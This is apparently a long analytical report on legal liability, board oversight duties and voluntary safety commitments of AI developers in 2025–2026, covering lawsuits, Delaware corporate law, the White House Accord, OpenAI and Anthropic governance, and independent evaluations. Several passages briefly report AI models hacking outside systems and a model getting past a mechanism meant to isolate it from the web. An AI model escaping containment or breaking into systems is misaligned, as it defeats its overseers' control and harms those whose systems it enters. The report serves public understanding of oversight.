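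Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not against other defendants, so it matters that Judge Conway kept Google in Garcia's case. A family may get almost nothing from a failed start-up but still be able to collect from a large company that supplied or funded the chatbot, if it has a valid claim against that company. Insurance may cover some claims, but probably not the largest. According to the non-profits suing Anthropic, the company told investors in November that a catastrophe involving AI might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover.

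The sale could also affect future users. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any buyer should have to check users' ages, limit minors' open-ended chats and protect users' conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general had been negotiating safety terms with the company before it filed but had not reached an agreement. Only Kentucky had sued the company, in January.

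Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chat to users it identified as minors. The attorneys general noted that this restriction was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it. Governments can usually continue enforcement suits during a bankruptcy, so Kentucky may still win an order against the company. The state would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy court.

### Which defences did developers use?

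| Defence | Where a developer raised it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot output is protected speech | *Garcia* | Judge not prepared to accept it at an early stage |
| A chatbot is not a product | *Garcia*; Florida State University suits | Failed against design claims in *Garcia*; no known ruling in the others |
| The company warned of errors | *Walters* | Helped OpenAI to win |
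| The user misused the product or broke its terms | *Raine* | No known ruling |
| Something other than the chatbot caused the death | *Raine* | No known ruling |
| The company could not foresee a user's crime and had no duty to warn | Florida State University suits | No known ruling |
| Section 230 | *Raine* | No known ruling |

It is uncertain whether Section 230 protects AI developers from these lawsuits. Stan wrote in June that courts had rejected it as a defence for chatbots, but the court in *Garcia* did not base its ruling on Section 230, and National Law Review lists it among the arguments AI companies may still make.

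None of these defences relies on the absence of AI rules. Some lawyer may have made that argument, since a formal answer to a lawsuit can include dozens of fallback arguments. But developers have not emphasized it in the cases where they had most reason to, which suggests that their lawyers don't expect it to work.

OpenAI came closest to using the absence of regulation as a defense outside court, when it responded to the eight states by asking for industry-wide rules. That request resembles the competition argument, but it doesn't address whether the company deceived parents in Iowa. The claim that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone about the Florida gunman also sounds similar, but it rests on general tort law rather than on a lack of AI rules.

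### What courts have decided

Courts have decided only a few narrow points so far. A Canadian tribunal held a deployer responsible for its chatbot's statement, a federal trial judge allowed claims about a chatbot's design to proceed, and a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim over a statement its reader did not believe. *Garcia* and the Meta case settled without a decision on whether the companies were legally at fault. Nobody yet knows whether a jury would find that a chatbot caused a suicide, how much care a developer owes a distressed user, or how much a teenager's breach of the terms of use matters.

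No suit over a chatbot's role in a death or injury is known to have reached a jury verdict. The nearest example is a suit against Tesla over a fatal crash, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. The driver had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, and had reached down for a dropped phone. Tesla blamed the driver. The jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and it ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

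## What are boards and executives expected to do?

The Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay, but none of the people who ran the company had to. Still, the people in a company who decide to release a product have duties of their own.

In most companies, the chief executive or another senior manager approves a release. Safety researchers can object, but they rarely have a veto. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, though most boards meet only a few times a year and depend on managers for information. Shareholders elect the directors, so anyone with most of the votes ultimately controls the company.

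Objections from staff sometimes work. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Company law does address warnings that executives receive but don't pass on, though less than many people would expect.

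### Business judgment and the oversight duty

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the duties of their directors and officers. They owe those duties to the company and its shareholders, so a user harmed by a chatbot cannot sue a director for breaching them.

When shareholders challenge a board's decision, Delaware courts presume under the business judgment rule that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise. The rule exists because business involves risk, and even sensible risks can look foolish once they fail.

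The rule protects directors from shareholder lawsuits about equally whether they release a profitable model or delay it because they think it is dangerous. A board therefore can't credibly claim that its duty to shareholders forced it to release the model.

Petrin notes that Delaware requires directors to consider all the material information reasonably available before they decide. But since 1986, Delaware has let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. So a shareholder who wants money from a director generally has to show disloyalty or bad faith.

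Boards also fail when they never consider a danger. The duty of oversight covers those cases. It comes from a 1996 Delaware decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. He also called a claim that they failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable only if they "utterly" failed to set up such a system or "consciously" failed to monitor the one they had.

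For years, shareholders almost always lost these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an important exception. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no requirement that managers report problems to it. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, and managers' compliance with regulations did not show that the board was monitoring safety.

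A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claims against the directors proceed, and their insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

The McDonald's decision of 2023 extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day. Shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must also gather information and act on warning signs, usually within their own area, and report serious problems to their superiors or the board.

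If the McDonald's decision is applied to an AI developer, a head of research who learns that test models keep reaching the open internet must deal with the problem or tell someone who can. An executive who considers the warning and honestly thinks it mistaken is probably not liable, but one who hides it to protect a launch date may be. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarised emails, seen by the New York Times, in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing. Those emails would matter in an oversight suit, but a court would also want to know why the executives wanted speed and what they told the board.

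### Does missing regulation protect directors?

Caremark's directors were sued over breaches of healthcare law, and Blue Bell and Boeing sold products that government agencies regulated in detail. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable when a company merely took a bad risk.

The leading case concerns Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on assets tied to risky mortgages. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored obvious signs of trouble in the housing market. In 2009, the Delaware court dismissed the oversight claims. The judge reasoned that taking risks is part of a bank's business, and that punishing directors for misjudging a risk would defeat the business judgment rule.

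A case about SolarWinds, a software company, is closer to AI. Hackers hid malicious code in its software and exposed as many as 18,000 customers. The board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board about it for more than two years. A Delaware judge still dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but found that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any cybersecurity law or that the directors acted in bad faith. He left open whether a board could ever be liable for failing to monitor a business risk.

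The absence of regulation may therefore protect directors against suits by shareholders more than it protects the company against suits by the people it injures. If the companion chatbot company loses a negligence case to the teenager's family, and a shareholder then sues the directors to recover the cost, the absence of regulation may help the directors more than it helped the company.

| | The family sues the company | A shareholder sues the directors |
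|---|---|---|
| Fault the plaintiff must prove | The company took less than reasonable care | The directors acted in bad faith |
| Effect of having no AI rule | Reasonable care is harder to prove | The court may treat the danger as ordinary business risk |
| Who receives the money | The family | The company |

The shareholder could easily lose on the same facts that won the family's case. Even a successful shareholder suit would give the family nothing.

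Petrin's paper makes the best argument that this gap is closing. He thinks court rulings on what companies owe outsiders should also shape what directors owe the company. After an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what their boards would do with that fact. Petrin answers that litigation over a kind of harm, especially if it succeeds, puts managers on notice, and that failing to prevent similar harm "would become difficult to defend". He also thinks *Marchand* may help shareholders of companies whose main business is AI.

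Petrin is right that directors can't easily plead ignorance once their company has been sued. But knowing that a product is dangerous is different from knowing that it is illegal, and a board that reads a complaint, investigates and decides to keep selling has responded to the warning, even if badly. His argument is strongest when the suit alleges that the company is breaking the law. Ten states have accused OpenAI of offences such as deceiving the public, and directors who ignored those accusations would be in a worse position than the directors of SolarWinds were. Petrin acknowledges that holding directors liable remains difficult and that nobody has tested Delaware's oversight rules on AI.

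*Marchand* supports both sides. Blue Bell's compliance with regulations did not protect its directors, which suggests that the danger to customers mattered more than the rules. But the court also treated food safety as a matter of legal compliance, and a judge could use that to distinguish a case about a chatbot that no safety agency regulates.

New AI laws make the distinction between illegal conduct and lawful risk-taking less important. Under California's SB 53, if the board of a large developer lets managers ignore the company's safety framework, it is overlooking a breach of law, and shareholders can bring a conventional oversight claim. Directors are safest from such claims when the harm is one that legislators have not covered, such as harm to a single user.

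### The White House Accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, alongside the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang). The Accord's text, which also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes four layers of controls, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

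1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
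4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They thought it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but committed to them "regardless of whether this is required of companies". A signatory that later blames a failure of its controls on the absence of regulation will contradict a document its own leader signed.

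However, it did not commit them to much detail. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force set on December 3. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. No date applies to the auditors' findings.

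The Accord has no penalties and no enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, and that government should not stifle a technology in which the United States leads China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that rapid progress had made earlier legislative ideas obsolete. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

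David Sacks defended the Accord by arguing that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. That is mostly true of compensation, though courts can also order a company to stop. But if existing liability is the reason not to regulate AI, as Sacks argues, a developer that harms someone cannot also use the lack of regulation to escape liability.

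Critics also doubted that the Accord would change much. The companies already had several of the practices in place, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that such controls sometimes fail. For example, the model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to so much trust in self-policing. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders.

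Khanna's change would fix the Accord's main weakness. A company now chooses its own auditor, receives the findings, and doesn't have to share them with anyone else. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the agreement "a start", which seems fair.

The board committee may have more legal effect than the companies intended. In *Marchand*, the directors faced an oversight claim because no reports reached them. A committee that receives an auditor's reports has a monitoring system, which protects its members from that claim. But the reports also create a record of every warning the members received, and directors who read about a serious breach of law and do nothing risk the other kind of oversight claim. A company that falsely tells customers it has met its commitments could also violate consumer-protection law.

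### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures that, on paper, give safety more weight than an ordinary company would. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the business affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors extra legal protection if they put safety first, but rarely compels them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

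The conditions that state officials attached to OpenAI's structure are more demanding. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. They secured several promises:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
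- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its information.

This is the strongest formal veto that any leading developer has made public. Its main limitations are that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and that the committee can stop only what it knows about. Beaumont credits OpenAI's researchers for the GPT-6.1 Astra delay, so that account does not show how readily the committee would act against management.

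OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had undisputed power to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board can't use a veto over releases if it only hears about them afterwards. The attorneys general's conditions address that problem better than the old structure did, because Kolter has a right to information and the states can object if OpenAI breaks its promises.

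### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The Trust's main power is to elect directors, not to approve models. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release models.

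loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in early October. The Trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive breaks ties. If the three directors the Trust had chosen voted to stop a release and the other three voted to go ahead, Dario Amodei would therefore have decided the matter. Filling the vacant seat would give the Trust's directors a majority.

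When Anthropic filed to list its shares on October 26, it proposed a single special share that would give its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust would still elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. He thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

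The directors the Trust has chosen fit that description. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, so he at least knows an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them. Directors don't need to be AI researchers, but without independent expertise they have to trust management's account of the risk.

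Founder control can protect safety because the founders can refuse investors who demand a faster launch. But outside shareholders cannot stop founders who want to launch too early, and the Trust's power may not last through a serious dispute. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check how easily shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

### What investors can and cannot do

Investors have asked for more formal oversight of AI for several years, usually through shareholder proposals, which the company puts to a vote but does not have to follow. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, proposed that Amazon create a board committee on AI. The proposal received about a tenth of the votes, but similar proposals limited to reports on the use of AI received more than a third at Apple and over 40 per cent at Netflix. Investors seem more willing to ask for information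 than to tell a board how to organise itself.

Shareholders have the least influence at several companies where it might matter most. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's co-founders control a majority at Alphabet. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing created five classes of common stock and offered the public only one. Shareholders who dislike how these companies handle safety can sell their shares, but they can't replace the directors.

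Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe the risks of investing in them. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in a leaked version of its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Duball reported that the company also told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

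These disclosures mainly protect a company from claims by its investors. Someone who buys shares after reading the warning can't easily claim that Anthropic hid the danger. Like other general warnings, the disclosures do little to protect the company from claims by an injured user. Uncertainty about which law applies gives investors a reason to worry, but it doesn't give the company a defence.

A warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet had told investors that privacy failures could harm its business. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that shareholders could sue over this warning because they alleged that the company already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. An AI developer whose agents have broken into other companies' systems would take a similar risk by telling investors only that such break-ins might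 occur.

Disclosure also doesn't commit the company to act. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that the company plans to admit embedded evaluators even if other developers don't, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing gives the company "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity first. Investors at least now know that the promise is flexible. They will also put pressure on it, since Anthropic is likely to ask them for patience in its first years as a listed company while it spends billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

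### Should executives be personally liable?

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that executives can make billions from a dangerous decision while risking nothing themselves, and that a fine is just another expense for a very rich company. He says his personal legal responsibility at Nutrafol kept him awake at night, made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist, and meant that bad news reached him early.

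He wants consequences for executives who knowingly release a system with serious risks, underfund safety teams, ignore their warnings or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he doesn't say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Executives are already liable for wrongs they personally take part in, which is why the Raine family and Florida could name Altman in their suits. Tsetis therefore exaggerates when he writes that nothing holds AI leaders personally accountable. But a plaintiff has to connect the executive to the particular decision at issue, and companies usually insure their leaders or repay their legal costs.

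American food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rodents contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the contamination and failed to, not that he intended it. His fine was $250, though the same law allows prison sentences. This kind of liability requires the company to have broken a safety statute first, so the absence of AI rules protects executives more here than in an ordinary injury case.

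Britain's rules for senior bankers are a more developed model. Since 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023, for example, they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts.

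An AI version could require each developer to name the executive responsible for release decisions, for containing models during testing, and for acting on reports of harm. Assigning these duties in advance would reduce the problem of many hands. The scheme would also need a regulator and rules to enforce. SB 53 contains a few such rules, but its penalties apply to companies rather than their managers.

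Critics of personal liability worry about scapegoats. A company could name a safety officer who has no power to stop a launch as its "responsible executive", then blame that person when something goes wrong. Even Abarca, the head of technology who was fined, may have been answering for a timetable that others wanted. A good law would base responsibility on actual authority and treat a chief executive who overruled the safety officer as the person who made the decision.

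Excessive caution is harder to prevent. Suppose a release would benefit its users by $100 million and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the release is worthwhile. An executive who would get a $1 million bonus if it went well, but has a 1 per cent chance of going to prison, might refuse to approve it. With no personal risk, the same executive might approve it for the bonus even if the chance of harm were 50 per cent and the expected harm were $500 million. Holding people liable only if they ignored known dangers or failed to take reasonable steps would largely avoid both problems, though frightened executives may still refuse to release some useful products.

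Petrin expects the law to move in the other direction. He thinks that as AI takes over more decisions, managers' personal fault may matter very little, and courts will ask whether the company as a whole used AI safely. Managers would mainly be responsible for having sound systems and controls. That makes sense for harm that no individual could have foreseen, but less sense for the cases Tsetis has in mind, in which an identifiable person read a warning and launched anyway.

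### A worked release decision

Suppose the companion chatbot company has created a board committee of three independent directors. Managers want to launch a version that remembers past conversations. An outside evaluator simulated 400 long conversations with unhappy teenagers, and in 6 of them (1.5 per cent) the chatbot encouraged the user to hide problems from family. The company estimates that real teenagers have about 2,000 such conversations with the chatbot each month, so it should expect the chatbot to give this encouragement in about 30 of them.

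Engineers add a filter and test it on 300 new conversations with no failures. Managers report that they have fixed the problem and ask for approval. A two-month delay would cost $4 million.

After 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent, or 20 bad conversations a month. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the product would probably cause no more than one bad conversation a month, the company would need about 6,000 clean tests. The committee can reasonably ask for these, since simulated conversations cost little to run, but real teenagers may behave differently from simulated ones.

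The committee should also ask:

- Does the evaluator agree with the managers' summary, and did any employee object? The directors should read the evaluator's report themselves. Petrin describes a 2026 Australian case in which a court warned directors not to substitute AI-generated summaries for careful reading of board papers.
- How badly could a bad conversation hurt someone, and could the company put it right?
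- Could the company launch in a safer way, for example only to users whose age it has checked?
- Which laws, court rulings and public promises apply? That no statute requires age checks belongs in the answer, but it does not settle whether to have them.
- After launch, what evidence would make the company switch the feature off, and who could do so at night or on a weekend?

Suppose the directors refuse a general release but let the company offer the feature to adults who pass an age check. They will reconsider younger users after 6,000 tests and a review by child health specialists. The minutes should record the evidence they saw, the options they rejected, any dissent, their reasons, and the name of the executive responsible for each condition. Shareholders who suspect a failure of oversight usually ask for the minutes first. Blue Bell's minutes hurt its directors because they showed no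 regular discussion of food safety.

If an adult user still comes to harm, the business judgment rule will almost certainly protect the directors, though the company may be liable for carelessness.

The committee can block a launch only if the company's rules require its written consent for every launch. The evaluator should report directly to the committee, and managers should not be able to dismiss the evaluator or cut the testing budget. A founder with most of the votes could still replace the directors and launch the next day. The company could make that harder by requiring 60 days' notice and a published explanation before anyone removes a committee member, and by keeping the committee's refusal in force in the meantime.

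## Have companies kept the promises they made in place of regulation?

A rule that a company sets for itself, such as a board committee's veto over launches, is useful only if the company still obeys it when doing so hurts its business. AI developers have made many such promises since 2023, some explicitly as a stopgap. The companies that made commitments to the White House that year said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

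A developer that has kept its promises can answer the abdication charge by saying that it acted on the danger without waiting for a law. That answer is much weaker if the developer dropped its promises once a rival got ahead.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy).

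*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators that quote the original text of the commitments. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, gave a company a point for each indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

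The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. If so, a high score doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did.

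Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.

These scores count only what companies chose to disclose, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. They have the strongest reason to withhold details about security, because those details might help a thief. A company that kept 80 per cent of its promises but documented only two thirds of those would score 53 per cent, the same as one that kept 53 per cent and documented all of them.

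The scoring method could also overstate how well companies kept their promises. They averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and model-weight security for only three, so good reporting can more than make up for poor security in a company's score.

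### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. Much of the institute's money came from a 2021 cryptocurrency donation by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged the grades.

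| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Published a safety framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

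The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the index still gives it a C+. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The index also changed between editions. The winter edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. The summer edition added Mistral and two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, so a lower grade may partly reflect the new indicators.

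The index also doesn't directly measure whether companies keep their word. The experts apply their own standards and decide how much weight to give each indicator, so a company can get a poor grade without breaking any promise. Some indicators concern the institute's own projects, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered in winter. Five also answered in summer, this time without xAI. The survey supplies evidence for other indicators too, so a company that ignores it may not get credit for practices it has.

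The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its findings about particular promises are more useful here than its overall grades.

### Human rights assessments

The World Benchmarking Alliance, an Amsterdam non-profit funded mainly by governments and foundations, looked for something closer to the due diligence in the UN Guiding Principles. Its *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports that none of the 200 influential digital technology companies it examined provided evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering the AI they develop, buy or use.

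None of the 200 companies passed, but the test was demanding. A company that had assessed nine of its ten AI systems would fail along with one that had assessed none, and many of the 200 mainly deploy AI rather than develop it. Still, many of these companies have published principles for responsible AI, and the result shows that far fewer have demonstrated that they apply them.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

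At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether they kept this promise. Each framework would explain what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Seven of the nine companies in the index signed, and five of those had published a framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai had not, more than a year after the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and said it would finish within three months, but took six months.

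Most of these companies kept their promise to publish frameworks, but the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold. In some cases, the pause now depends on what competitors do. The frameworks also rarely express their thresholds in numbers, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and xAI's framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to halt a release, so a company could fully comply with a framework like these without ever having to stop anything.

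Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That seems right for the pause pledges but is less clear for the frameworks as a whole, since several companies made theirs more detailed over the same period. Google DeepMind, for example, added sections on manipulation and on models used inside the company.

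### Late reports and other lapses

The 2023 signatories also promised the White House a public report on each significant new model. In 2025, three well-known releases fell short of that standard:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an "experimental" model and published a short safety document about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model.
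- xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments, released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

A report published a few weeks after a model's release comes too late to help the millions of people who have already started using the model decide whether to use it. Google and OpenAI could both argue that their promise didn't cover the release in question, because so much depends on how words like "significant" are interpreted. California now requires a report when a frontier developer releases a new model, so a similar delay could lead to a penalty.

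OpenAI made a more precise promise in July 2023, pledging 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. This appears to be the broken pledge on computing power that eight states cited when they sued OpenAI in October 2026.

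### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic acted quickly on its September 2026 promise to admit embedded evaluators. On October 15, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had given six METR employees equipment and workspace.

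The company could move fast partly because METR was already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's latest stay at Anthropic began on August 12, a month before Amodei announced the commitment. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. As for Karpf's question about who pays, METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

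On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and slowing rivals down is arguably good for safety, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

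Outside access still revealed something the public would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher than two. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false.

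In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

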